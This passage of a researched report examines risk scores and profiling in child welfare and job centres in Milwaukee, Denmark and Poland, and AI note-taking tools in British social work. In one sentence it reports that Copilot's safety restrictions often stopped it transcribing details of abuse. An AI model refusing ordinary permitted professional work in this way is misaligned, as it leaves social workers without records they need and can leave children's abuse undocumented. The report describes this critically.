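The researchers found that, of all the items on the form, poor cooperation with the agency had the strongest association with a high overall risk rating. Each extra point on the cooperation scale was associated with about 52% higher odds of a worse overall rating. Caseworkers score cooperation themselves, so parents who distrust the agency or have met an unhelpful caseworker may be rated as higher risk. The item measures how parents respond to help but not how good that help was.

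In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,391 notes on 462 families, written between 2019 and 2021 by child-welfare staff who help parents get their children back. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 19 topics, which the researchers then named. The topics included drug use and violence, but also rent, bus travel, missed visits and parents' complaints about caseworkers. One note described a mother whose partner had kicked down her front door and whose landlord had no other flat to offer until September at the earliest. A score based on her history would include the violence but probably not the wait for a flat.

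The study shows that notes contain such details, but not how much they matter. The researchers gave the software starting words such as "rent", "court" and "voicemail", so it was bound to find topics about housing and procedure. Saxena and colleagues also warned against using the notes to predict abuse, because parents appear in them only as caseworkers saw them. That warning also applies to newer attempts to analyse casenotes with language models.

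### How far one agency can stand for others

The Milwaukee findings about CANS are the most likely to apply elsewhere in Wisconsin, because every agency there works under the same state rules and payment formula. The pressure to raise a rating comes from that formula and the shortage of foster homes, not from anything specific to SaintA. However, nobody has checked whether caseworkers at other agencies respond the same way. Where CANS does not affect payments, staff should have no financial motive to raise ratings, though they might still adjust answers to get a child a service or a bed.

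The enthusiasm for 7ei is harder to generalise. SaintA invented the tool, built its reputation on it and has used the approach to train more than 50,000 people across the country. Its staff were comparing their own agency's creation with forms the state had imposed, and the people most likely to dislike 7ei may have been among the many case managers who had already left. The researchers did not interview foster parents, parents or children. Foster parents could have said whether the payments covered the cost of care without inflated ratings, which would largely settle whether caseworkers were gaming the system or repairing it.

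## Scoring the unemployed in Denmark and Poland

Milwaukee's caseworkers adjusted children's ratings partly because foster parents' pay depended on them. Job advisers have faced a similar temptation because scores can affect the help unemployed people receive. Public employment services cannot offer everybody a training course, a subsidised job or frequent interviews, so many have used software to decide who comes first, which researchers call profiling. Job centres in Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland and France have used some form of it.

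The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment (STAR) used a statistical model to give caseworkers an estimate of how likely a newly unemployed person was to stay out of work for a long time. The agency wanted caseworkers to hold better first interviews with the people at risk. In Poland, counsellors' computers used a points formula written by the labour ministry to sort every unemployed person into one of three groups, and the law set which help each group could apply for.

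While developing its tool, STAR obtained a comparison of profiling in Sweden, Germany, Australia and Ireland, which gave it some warning of how staff might react. According to *Profilering af ledige*, from the Danish social research centre VIVE, caseworkers in Australia and Ireland resisted less, possibly because a purely statistical model ran separately from their work. Swedish caseworkers in particular felt they were losing autonomy. Swedish and German caseworkers also had more education and a stronger background in social work, which seemed to affect how useful they found the tools. Caseworkers may therefore accept a score more easily when it is kept separate from their work, though it then can't help them much.

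### What Danish caseworkers wanted instead

Researchers in Copenhagen held workshops where data scientists and caseworkers discussed what a decision tool for job centres should do. According to *Shifting Concepts of Value* (2020), by Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt, the data scientists wanted to predict individual risk, while the caseworkers wanted other kinds of support.

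The caseworkers' position makes sense given what they have to decide. If a model estimates that a man has a 60% chance of long-term unemployment, his caseworker still has to work out whether he needs a medical assessment, a course or a few weeks' trial in a workplace, and the percentage does not help with that choice. The number is more useful to an agency that has to divide a budget between thousands of people.

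Møller and Hildebrandt then asked a larger group of caseworkers which decisions they would hand over. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes the workshop, which the three researchers organised with the Danish Association of Social Workers in October 2019. Of the 35 to 40 caseworkers who came, nine or ten had worked in a job centre.

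The researchers gave participants the story of an unemployed 40-year-old with two children, an IT qualification, arthritis and early signs of depression. In the story, the job centre moves this person from "job-ready" to "activity-ready", meaning not yet able to take a job. Participants discussed four decisions in groups and then voted individually on what part an algorithm might play in each.

| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
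|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical documentation | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a "soft start" in an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the person to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Large majorities of caseworkers welcomed advice from an algorithm, but hardly any wanted it to decide, except on the medical documents. They wanted advice mostly for reasons other than doubt about their own judgement. A manager has to approve what a job centre pays doctors for documentation, and caseworkers thought a recommendation from the software would strengthen their request. They also wanted support in conversations with unemployed people. One imagined telling somebody that most people in the same situation had benefited from a particular internship.

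Much of the software's appeal to caseworkers was therefore that it gave them something to show other people. That could help a caseworker get money from a reluctant manager. Using it to persuade an unemployed person is more troubling, because that person cannot check the figures and may lose benefits for refusing.

Some requests were more modest. One caseworker wanted help with medical records because it was hard to tell what the doctors meant. Another remembered Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, and wished for something similar that would point out that a man had not finished any of his last nine internships. The same caseworker said the advice "should not be archived". If advice is stored, a manager can later compare it with what the caseworker did, so ignoring it could have consequences.

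Others were wary. One compared the software to satellite navigation, which leaves people lost when they have to find their own way, and said, "I'm afraid that we will lose some of our professionalism". Another expected caseworkers to consult each other less if the software gave them the advice they usually got from colleagues.

### Records that several people write

To check the workshop votes, Flügge and colleagues conducted five interviews and several short telephone interviews, and observed six meetings between caseworkers and unemployed people. This follow-up made requesting medical documentation, which had seemed the simplest decision, look much harder.

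One caseworker had recently first met a client in a psychiatric hospital, shortly before the client's discharge. Doctors may still be working out a diagnosis then, and a request for records may produce nothing useful. Other clients see the request as a sign that the caseworker does not believe them. A request sent automatically could therefore come at the wrong time and damage the relationship the caseworker needs later. The workshop had tested a hypothetical tool on a hypothetical person, and experienced staff had simplified their own job when they discussed it in the abstract.

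The observations also showed that many people contribute to a decision that the system records under one name. To prepare for a meeting, a caseworker reads colleagues' notes, doctors' statements and documents from unions. Earlier research on Danish job centres found this material spread over more than 20 IT systems. Caseworkers also write notes for each other, for example that somebody is depressed or easily becomes aggressive, so that the next caseworker knows before the meeting.

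A tool that advises one caseworker at one moment leaves out most of this cooperation, and its advice may also rest on misleading records. One caseworker was helping a woman who had used cannabis for years. Addiction alone did not exempt her from the rules for job-ready people, such as applying for two jobs a week. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could begin treatment, and suggested a joint meeting with her rehabilitation counsellor. Otherwise she might well have missed appointments, and the caseworker would have had to cut her benefits. Training data drawn from this file would include the sick leave but not the fact that the caseworker had bent a rule to prevent a sanction.

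*We Would Never Write That Down* (2021), by Anette Petersen and three colleagues, found that caseworkers at a Danish job centre sorted unemployed people by informal judgements of their character, which staff could have recorded but considered wrong to put in writing. The IT University of Copenhagen's *Research suggests that predictive modelling is not a good replacement* presents the article as evidence against replacing caseworkers' assessments with predictions. That conclusion is sound, but leaving these judgements unrecorded also protects unemployed people from having a stranger's opinion of them on file for years, and recording them to make the data more complete would remove that protection.

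### A trial with the staff of an insurance fund

*Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?* (Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested whether a decision tool harms the staff who use it. The experiment involved a Danish unemployment insurance fund, a membership organisation that pays benefits to insured workers. The fund was introducing the tool to support its counselling of newly unemployed members.

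The researchers drew on psychological theories to predict that IT projects might harm staff in two ways. Staff might become more cynical about change, expecting reforms to fail or distrusting the reasons for them. They might also develop change fatigue, the weariness that comes from repeated reorganisation. The researchers registered these hypotheses in advance and tested them in a randomised trial.

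The researchers found no evidence that the tool made things worse for employees. Unplanned analyses suggested that the overall result might hide smaller effects, or effects that varied with how long employees had worked for the fund. Variation with length of service is plausible, since someone who has seen several systems come and go may react differently from a new recruit. But unplanned comparisons often turn up differences by chance, so this possibility should be tested in its own trial.

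The result counts against the broad claim that any new decision tool wears staff out. It is much weaker evidence about burden, because cynicism and fatigue are attitudes to change, and an employee could keep a good attitude while spending ten more minutes on each case. The trial also covered one tool in one fund, so it had limited power to detect small effects. Staff elsewhere have complained most about tools that come with compulsory forms, written justifications or managers who track disagreement, and the trial does not show how the fund's employees would have reacted to those.

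### Three profiles in Poland

Poland's labour ministry began work on profiling the unemployed in 2012, when unemployment was above 13% and there was little money to help people back into work. The law gave priority to groups such as young people and the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90% of the registered unemployed, so job centres had to choose among them. The ministry considered their choices opaque and arbitrary, so in 2014 it introduced a computer system that applied the same criteria everywhere.

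Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain how it worked. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. A counsellor obtained the others in an interview. The software combined the points into two measures, called distance from the labour market and readiness for work, and assigned a profile:

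- Profile I was for people with the best prospects. They could get help with finding vacancies and, in some cases, other support such as money to start a business.
- Profile II was for people in the middle, who could apply for the widest range of help.
- Profile III was for people with the poorest prospects. They lost access to the regular programmes and could use only special or outsourced ones, which few job centres offered.

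Officials had set the formula so that 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 they quietly changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin research institute, gives the actual shares as 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. About a third of unemployed people, those in profile III, therefore lost most of their access to help. Nobody had tested the formula against data on who later found work.

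The interview was supposed to produce an objective diagnosis. Counsellors asked open questions and then ticked answers from a list that the unemployed person could not see. The ministry advised them to hide the list because it feared people would give false answers to get more help. One question asked what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of a job. The possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way and working without a contract. Counsellors had to record a yes or a no even when someone would gladly commute for good pay but not for the minimum wage.

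Another question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that one counsellor chose "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if the person was dirty. Other counsellors looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as ill health, or made sure the person ended up in profile III regardless of their points.

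Counsellors had very little time for each interview. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Soon after the launch, one short-staffed office was interviewing 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, enough to fill a working day without a break. According to ministry figures, the national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many counsellors must have guessed some answers or taken them from the file.

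### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

The law left the final decision to counsellors, who could replace the computer's profile but rarely did. They changed it in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. For a counsellor with 234 people, that means about one or two changes in a full round of interviews. *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, puts the figure at just under 1%. Later rates were higher but stayed below 4%.

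Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska blame the procedure for much of this. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time away from the next person in the queue. The ministry could see every change, and a warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system recorded each one. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The ministry's handbook also presented changing a profile mainly as a defence against cheating, for use when a person's attitude did not seem to fit their answers. It gave counsellors little encouragement to change a profile because they thought the formula had missed something.

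Staff may have rarely overridden the profiles out of fear, but counsellors may also have agreed with most of them or not cared enough to argue. Paperwork and surveillance probably don't fully explain the low override rate, since Allegheny's supervisors faced both and still overrode more than a third of the high-risk defaults. However, the Allegheny figure covers only high scores, while the Polish one covers every case.

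Polish counsellors also had an easier way around the algorithm than Allegheny's staff, whose model relied mostly on existing records. A counsellor who disliked the likely result could tick a different answer before the software calculated the profile. This required no justification and did not appear in the override statistics. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes from interviews, documents and statistics that such workarounds partly explain why counsellors who disliked the algorithm so rarely corrected it. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, others treated the computer's answer as final, and others used it as one part of a broader assessment.

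So the 0.58% does not measure how much influence counsellors had. They lost most of their influence at the end of the process, where managers could see it, but kept much of it during the interview. This did not help unemployed people. One man told the researchers that he had not known the interview was for profiling and did not know which profile he had. He could not appeal in any case. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the factors that shape counsellors' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This framework is a useful corrective to laboratory research that attributes people's deference to computers mainly to limits of human attention.

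Some counsellors found the tool saved them work. One said of people in profile III, "I don't have to take care of them", and was glad to have more time for people who might find a job. Some people in profile III came in only twice a year, while those in profile II might come every week. Staff believed many in profile III had registered only to get the free health insurance that came with unemployed status. Some no doubt had, but the profile also covered people with disabilities, chronic illnesses and addictions.

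Bonuses had the same effect, because job centres with better results received extra money that they could share among staff. A senior manager told the researchers that employees should "pick raisins", meaning choose motivated people from profile I for training, because they would probably find work and improve the figures. The software gave staff a reason to favour the people who needed the least help, although the ministry had hoped it would remove favouritism.

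In the Polish government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. These figures are stronger evidence than the interviews alone, because much of the research on the Polish system comes from a small group of people. Jędrzej Niklas, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch and HIIG articles, had worked with Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska on a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned on the issue. The figures on overrides and interview times come from the ministry.

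### Who had a hand in the tools

The difference between Denmark and Poland in consulting caseworkers is not clear-cut. The Danish workshops produced ideas, but nobody turned them into software that caseworkers then used for a year. STAR built its risk model separately, although sixteen local projects later worked out ways to use it in first interviews. When Flügge and colleagues did their fieldwork, caseworkers struggled to understand the model's prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people they met could see much value in it.

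In Poland, most counsellors only had to use the tool, but some had helped to make it. Staff from eight job centres joined the ministry's working group, which argued over the questions and the points for each answer, and 24 offices tested a draft. Some of these staff agreed with the ministry that many people registered as unemployed did not want a job, and saw profiling as a way to lighten the load on overstretched offices. Profiling did lighten the load as they intended, since counsellors spent less time on profile III.

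The Polish participants could influence the questionnaire's wording and points, but they could not get more counsellors or more money for training, and the ministry decided how many people should end up in each group. The Danish caseworkers were free to say what they wanted, and they asked for help in arguing for resources for individual clients. The Polish tool existed to ration those resources, so the ministry would still have had to decide whom to turn away even if it had consulted every counsellor about the questionnaire.

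This comparison only partly favours the Danish approach. Caseworkers can be enthusiastic about an imaginary assistant because it never crashes, needs no data entry and is not used by managers to monitor them. A fairer test would be to build the tool they described and ask them again after they had used it for a few months.

### How both scores ended

The Polish system was abolished after a court ruled against it on a legal point. The ministry had refused to publish the scoring rules until Panoptykon won a court case in 2016. Poland's Supreme Audit Office then found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ministry might have fixed this with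 a new law. AlgorithmWatch reports that, after years of criticism, it instead chose to abolish profiling by December 2019. Counsellors' complaints, including those about seven-minute interviews and overlooked homelessness, were part of that criticism but were not the reason the system was unlawful.

In Denmark, the main public challenge concerned the data in the model. In June 2020 the Danish Institute for Human Rights complained to the country's equal treatment board that the tool used "non-Western origin" as a criterion (Institut for Menneskerettigheder, *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet*, 2020). The following June, STAR investigated how people were using the tool, interviewing caseworkers and managers in eight job centres and two insurance funds, as well as eight unemployed people (STAR, 2021). The agency had trouble finding participants, which may suggest that the tool mattered little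 to them.

After this study, STAR told parliament that there were no professional grounds for keeping the statistical part of the tool, and that data protection rules also weighed against it. It ended the risk score for every group, including young people on education benefits, for whom it had suspended the score in 2019. This left the other part of the tool, a ten-question form that unemployed people could complete before their first interview.

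Polish counsellors in 2026 work without the three profiles. Danish job centres are in the middle of a larger reform, which starts from a complaint caseworkers would recognise about the time taken up by interviews and registration. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), the political agreement behind the reform, states that unemployed people and others attend more than 2.4 million interviews a year and that caseworkers spend as much time on registration as on the interviews. Københavns Kommune's *Orientering om beskæftigelsesreformens lovikrafttrædelser 1. februar* (2026), a briefing for Copenhagen's councillors, says the first phase mainly simplifies schemes and gives municipalities more freedom, with further changes in July 2026 and January 2027.

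The reform could also bring algorithms back. STAR's *Oversigt over bekendtgørelser og vejledninger* lists two new orders, in force from 1 February 2026, that give municipalities and the agency legal authority to use AI. *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a webinar by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, covers the duties that come with it under the European Union's AI Act, including transparency and staff training. The orders do not oblige municipalities to bring back a risk score. Municipalities could instead use AI to reduce the time caseworkers spend on registration, which predicting long-term unemployment did not do.

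## British social workers and AI note-taking

British social workers have mostly wanted software that would do their typing, whereas Danish caseworkers wanted software that would strengthen their case with a manager. When Wassall and colleagues interviewed thirteen social work professionals in February and March 2023, all of them described bad experiences with technology at work, and none wanted AI to support decisions about people. Many were still interested in AI that would take over administrative tasks, provided that social workers helped to design it. Councils have since bought a good deal of software for one of those tasks, writing up conversations, and social workers now have the new task of checking its drafts.

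### What the interviewees asked for

Several interviewees had learned to distrust promises about technology. One recalled that the government had developed a standard child-protection system, apparently the Integrated Children's System, without involving any social workers. Developers had consulted another interviewee about a different system but used little of the advice in the final product.

Their objections to decision tools went beyond missing facts about a case. One frontline worker pointed out that social workers already share the biggest decisions, such as whether to open a child protection investigation, with managers, health staff and the police. The worker found small everyday decisions harder, and a risk score would not help with those. The Colorado trial gives some reason to doubt this argument, because teams that already decided together still seem to have made better decisions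 when they could see a score.

The workers' own suggestions were more practical. One was for software to fill in details that several forms ask for, which the worker would then review. Six people wanted help finding services. One gave the example of a counselling service for 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse that takes referrals from a particular borough. Such a service might appear only on an obscure web page. Another had made a spreadsheet of local services for the team but could not keep it up to date. Some wanted software to sort their inboxes, but nearly half of the frontline workers doubted it would be accurate enough.

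The most original proposal concerned the indicative budgets that some case management systems calculate for adults' care. A social worker who thinks the figure is too low may change the assessment answers until the software produces a higher one, as Milwaukee's caseworkers did with children's ratings. The file then lists needs that the person may not have, and the council never learns that its formula was wrong. Under the proposal, a social worker who disagreed with the figure would first enter the budget the person needed and then justify it. The council could use these entries to correct the formula.

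This would replace a hidden adjustment with an open one. It would also bring back the written justification, which Allegheny's supervisors resented because nobody seemed to act on their comments. The council would therefore have to use what social workers wrote. Managers would still have to turn down some requests for lack of money, and social workers might then go back to adjusting the answers. Wassall and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it.

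Practitioners were divided on automatic transcription, which the interviewers raised because they were using transcription software themselves. Two strongly favoured it, and one thought it would save social workers "hours and hours a week". Two others worried that a transcript would miss the feeling behind the words. They also expected families to chat less freely if they knew software was noting everything, and one said casual remarks can turn out to be important.

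### From a recorded visit to a draft record

Social workers had good reason to want help with writing, since text-based work takes up at least 68% of their time, according to an estimate cited in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). Beam makes the best-known AI note-taking product, Magic Notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025.

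The social worker usually puts a phone on the table, explains the tool and asks permission to record the conversation. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, then summarises the transcript under the headings of a template the social worker has chosen, such as a case note or a needs assessment. The social worker corrects the draft and copies it into the council's case system. Instead of recording the family, some social workers dictate their recollections in the car after the visit and let the software organise them.

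Ordinary dictation software reproduces what somebody said, but a language model also selects, condenses and rephrases, and the template affects what it selects. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, gave an example in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. He said that the "general meeting" template includes the weather and the football results, while the formal supervision template leaves them out. The council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes so that the drafts would follow local practice.

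Councils report large time savings. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* describes a pilot in which staff spent 50 to 60% less time on case notes and assessments, and supervision write-ups fell from 40 minutes to less than 10. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* says practitioners in a pilot with 20 staff reported saving around 11 hours a week, more than a quarter of a normal working week. But people tend to overestimate hours when recalling them, as they did in Holmes and colleagues' focus groups, and a council that has just decided to buy a tool has little reason to question favourable results.

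### Inside seventeen councils

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect society, published a more thorough report, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews in 2025, most with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with managers and experts from industry and universities. The interviews covered 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to adult social care.

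The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, although others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly normal office hours for the first time in years. One used the time saved to message children about how their day at school had gone, beyond the contact the law requires. Many found it easier to listen when they did not have to take notes, and disabled and neurodivergent staff benefited in particular.

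The researchers mostly chose people who had used the tools, so they would have heard less from staff who avoided them, and there may be many of those. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use Magic Notes, and 300 use it regularly.

Even the enthusiasts had found errors. The most serious was a draft that referred to suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or described a family's pets or the weather when the important point was that the parents' intense arguments were distressing the child. One social worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting its drafts. According to NIHR's *AI Youth Council*, another interviewee said that safety restrictions often stopped Microsoft's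 Copilot from transcribing details of abuse. In child protection, these could be the most important details in the conversation.

Everyone agreed that the social worker must check the draft, which the industry calls keeping a "human in the loop", but they disagreed about what a check involved. Some interviewees went through the text line by line and saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the file. Nobody thought that errors were getting through in their own work, but several worried about their colleagues' records. Some of them must have been wrong, but a social worker would not normally learn about an error they had missed.

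The rules also varied. Some councils banned the tools for statutory work, such as formal assessments and safeguarding, while others encouraged staff to use them for it. Some police forces did not allow them in joint meetings. Without consistent rules, social workers often had to decide for themselves whether to record a child who had bad memories of police interviews, or an adult with paranoia. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reported that they could also face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-generated notes. The Institute recommended clearer guidance for statutory work, labels identifying AI-generated records, and a national centre to evaluate AI in public services.

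### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

The value of such a tool depends heavily on how carefully people check its drafts. Suppose a social worker makes ten visits a week and needs 60 minutes to write up each one by hand. With the tool, each write-up takes 10 minutes for choosing a template, tidying the draft and pasting it into the case system, plus the time spent checking. The shortest and longest checking times are within the range that the Institute's interviewees described, and the other figures are invented.

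| How the social worker checks the draft | Checking time | Total per visit | Effect over ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims it for glaring errors | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 8 hours saved |
| Compares it with memory and a few jottings | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours saved |
| Goes through it line by line against the transcript | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes lost |

The tool saves time as long as the check takes less than 50 minutes. In the middle row, each write-up takes half as long, roughly the saving Kingston reported, so a council could get that result with reasonably careful staff. But the staff who check least save the most time, so a council that counts only hours saved would treat them as its most successful users.

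The harm from skimming depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If one draft in fifty contained a false statement as serious as the one about suicidal thoughts, a team of ten social workers, each making ten visits a week, would receive two such drafts a week. If they caught half of these by skimming, about one such statement a week would still enter someone's file.

Nobody knows the real error rate. Bruff said it was hard to estimate because councils evaluate the tools one by one and mostly measure efficiency. Kingston found that its transcripts were more than 96% accurate, but the summaries could still be wrong, because a language model can add a false statement when it summarizes a perfect transcript.

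The comparison should also allow for mistakes in ordinary notes. English social workers writing their own records pasted the same text into several siblings' files, and tired people typing from memory in the evening forget things. Parker, a director at the Institute, accepts that responsible use of these tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. To find out, researchers would have to compare both with recordings of the same conversations.

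### How the record affects the decision

Transcription tools do not score people or make recommendations, and their supporters often compare them to a typist. Morgan also made this comparison, and said the council was gathering the same information as before and not asking the tool to analyse it. The comparison is reasonable if the draft stays close to what people said.

But most of the people who decide what happens next were not at the visit, so managers approving care packages, colleagues taking over cases and judges all depend heavily on the written record. If a summary gives three sentences to a woman's hobbies and one to her falls, the manager may approve less help, although no software has recommended this. Allegheny's supervisors could see a risk score of 19 and override it, but a manager reading a fluent assessment has no score to disagree with and no sign that something is missing.

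Some practitioners have noticed the software doing more than transcribing. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, one said a tool sometimes added details nobody had discussed. Another said of a summary, "It was almost making professional judgements", and would not paste it in as an assessment. Social workers also form judgements while they write. Someone who has to explain in writing why a mother seems frightened may realise that the explanation is weak, a problem they can more easily miss when correcting a finished paragraph.

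Bias in the summaries would be harder to catch than an invented symptom. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested for it in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman copied the care records of 617 older people from a London council, changing the person's gender in each copy. Language models summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the change of gender.

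Google's Gemma model described men's physical and mental health problems more often and more directly than women's, and it tended to play down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. A council therefore cannot tell from these results whether its own tool is biased. Both models date from 2024, and commercial products may use other models and change them without much notice, so someone would have to repeat the test on the tool the council uses now.

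A social worker checking one woman's summary would probably miss gender bias. Every sentence might be true, and the worker never sees the summary the software would have produced for a man in the same condition. Detecting the bias requires comparing many summaries, which a council or supplier could do but an individual social worker could not. Checking by social workers therefore protects reasonably well against wrong names and invented events, but poorly against a slight bias in every record.

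The recording may also be gone by the time anyone questions the file. Under Dumfries and Galloway's arrangement with Beam, the company deletes it within 90 days, which protects the family's privacy. If a parent disputes the file a year later, it is one person's word against another's, as it was before these tools existed, except that the social worker may not have written the disputed sentence.

### What carers think

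Meers and colleagues investigated what the people social workers talk to might think of AI note-taking. They surveyed carers in England through an online panel, with 1,102 remaining after they excluded 25 who failed an attention check. All of them read about Alex, a person with mobility problems who becomes tearful during a social worker's assessment. The researchers randomly assigned each carer one of three endings, in which the social worker typed notes by hand, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it.

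The carers then rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. For each, the researchers subtracted the percentage who disagreed that it was fair from the percentage who agreed. These are three of the results, in percentage points:

| The process... | Notes by hand | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
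| dealt with Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

On six of the nine aspects, the average ratings for the checked summary and the handwritten notes did not differ significantly. Carers rated the checked summary lower on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting no more information than necessary. The unchecked summary scored much worse on almost every aspect.

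The carers were judging a social worker who had made sure the summary was accurate. The Institute's interviews suggest that checks in practice range from that to a two-minute skim, and a family cannot tell which it will get. Public support for these tools therefore depends on how carefully social workers check the summaries, which councils mostly do not measure.

In written comments, some carers were enthusiastic, some rejected AI in social care altogether, and others disliked the idea but thought it inevitable with so little money available. Some would accept the tools under conditions, typically that a person made the decision and the client consented. Several wanted the client to see and correct the summary, which would also help with accuracy because the client is the only other person who remembers what was said. The study is limited by its use of an imaginary assessment and of carers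 who already belonged to a paid panel. About one in ten of the carers had had a needs assessment themselves.

Social workers report that few people refuse to be recorded. Some parents and carers in Dumfries and Galloway did, but Morgan acknowledged that children may go along with a recording because the adult has more power. When a family comes to the office for a formal planning meeting, the council tells people it is recording but does not ask for consent, on the ground that it is carrying out a public task.

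### National guidance

The government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care on 20 November 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), it covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations must take responsibility for governing the technology and supporting its use. This addresses one of the Institute's complaints, that individual social workers were carrying most of the risk.

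The announcement contains the kind of evidence that the Institute had criticised. It leads with a pilot in Swindon's adult social care service, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%, and gives no figures on accuracy or client outcomes. Meers and colleagues quote the same 63% from Sandwell Council's trial of Magic Notes. The match may be a coincidence, but the announcement does not explain how the Swindon figure was measured.

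Workers also need to know that guidance exists. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries in March 2025. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's general framework for generative AI, published more than a year earlier. Frontline workers knew less about such guidelines than other staff, although they used generative AI slightly more.

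Survey respondents in social welfare and housing were the least likely of any profession to use generative AI, at 49%. Users often relied on it for meeting minutes, and nearly 70% of respondents in the field worried about bias. The field had only 188 respondents across all the countries, drawn from an online panel that probably attracts people comfortable with technology. Many councils have also introduced note-taking tools since the survey. Its general finding on workload is more useful because it bears on what happens to the time these tools save.

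### Who gets the saved time

About 80% of the generative AI users in the survey said it made them more productive, and about 30% said it had raised what others expected of them. Fewer than 20% of users in Britain reported higher expectations, compared with more than half in South Africa, where organisations had gone furthest in adopting AI. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that higher demands may absorb the time saved. South African respondents were also younger and more often supervisors, which may explain part of the difference, but expectations in Britain could well rise as more employers buy these tools.

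Most of the social workers the Institute interviewed thought they were keeping the time they saved, so far. Parker reports that one team leader expected this to change if councils set higher caseloads or quicker appointments. Morgan said some other areas had already treated the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases. In Dumfries and Galloway, by contrast, AI note-taking was "not a cost saving exercise", because staff were already too busy.

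Swindon's figures do not clearly support ministers' claim that the tools give staff more time with people. The tool cut the write-up of a Care Act assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, but it also cut the conversation with the client from 90 minutes to 30. Social workers may have needed the extra hour only to take notes, and a frail person may prefer a shorter meeting. Whether anyone gained depends on how social workers used the time saved, which the announcement does not cover.

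Nobody in these studies describes a council dismissing social workers because of a transcription tool, but the tools may affect jobs in less visible ways. Dumfries and Galloway first considered hiring administrative staff to take over some of the paperwork, but it had no budget for them and Morgan did not want to cut frontline posts to pay for them. The council began its pilot in a team with significant vacancies. The software therefore did work that the council might otherwise have recruited people to do, and it could make it easier for a council with a tighter budget to leave such vacancies open.

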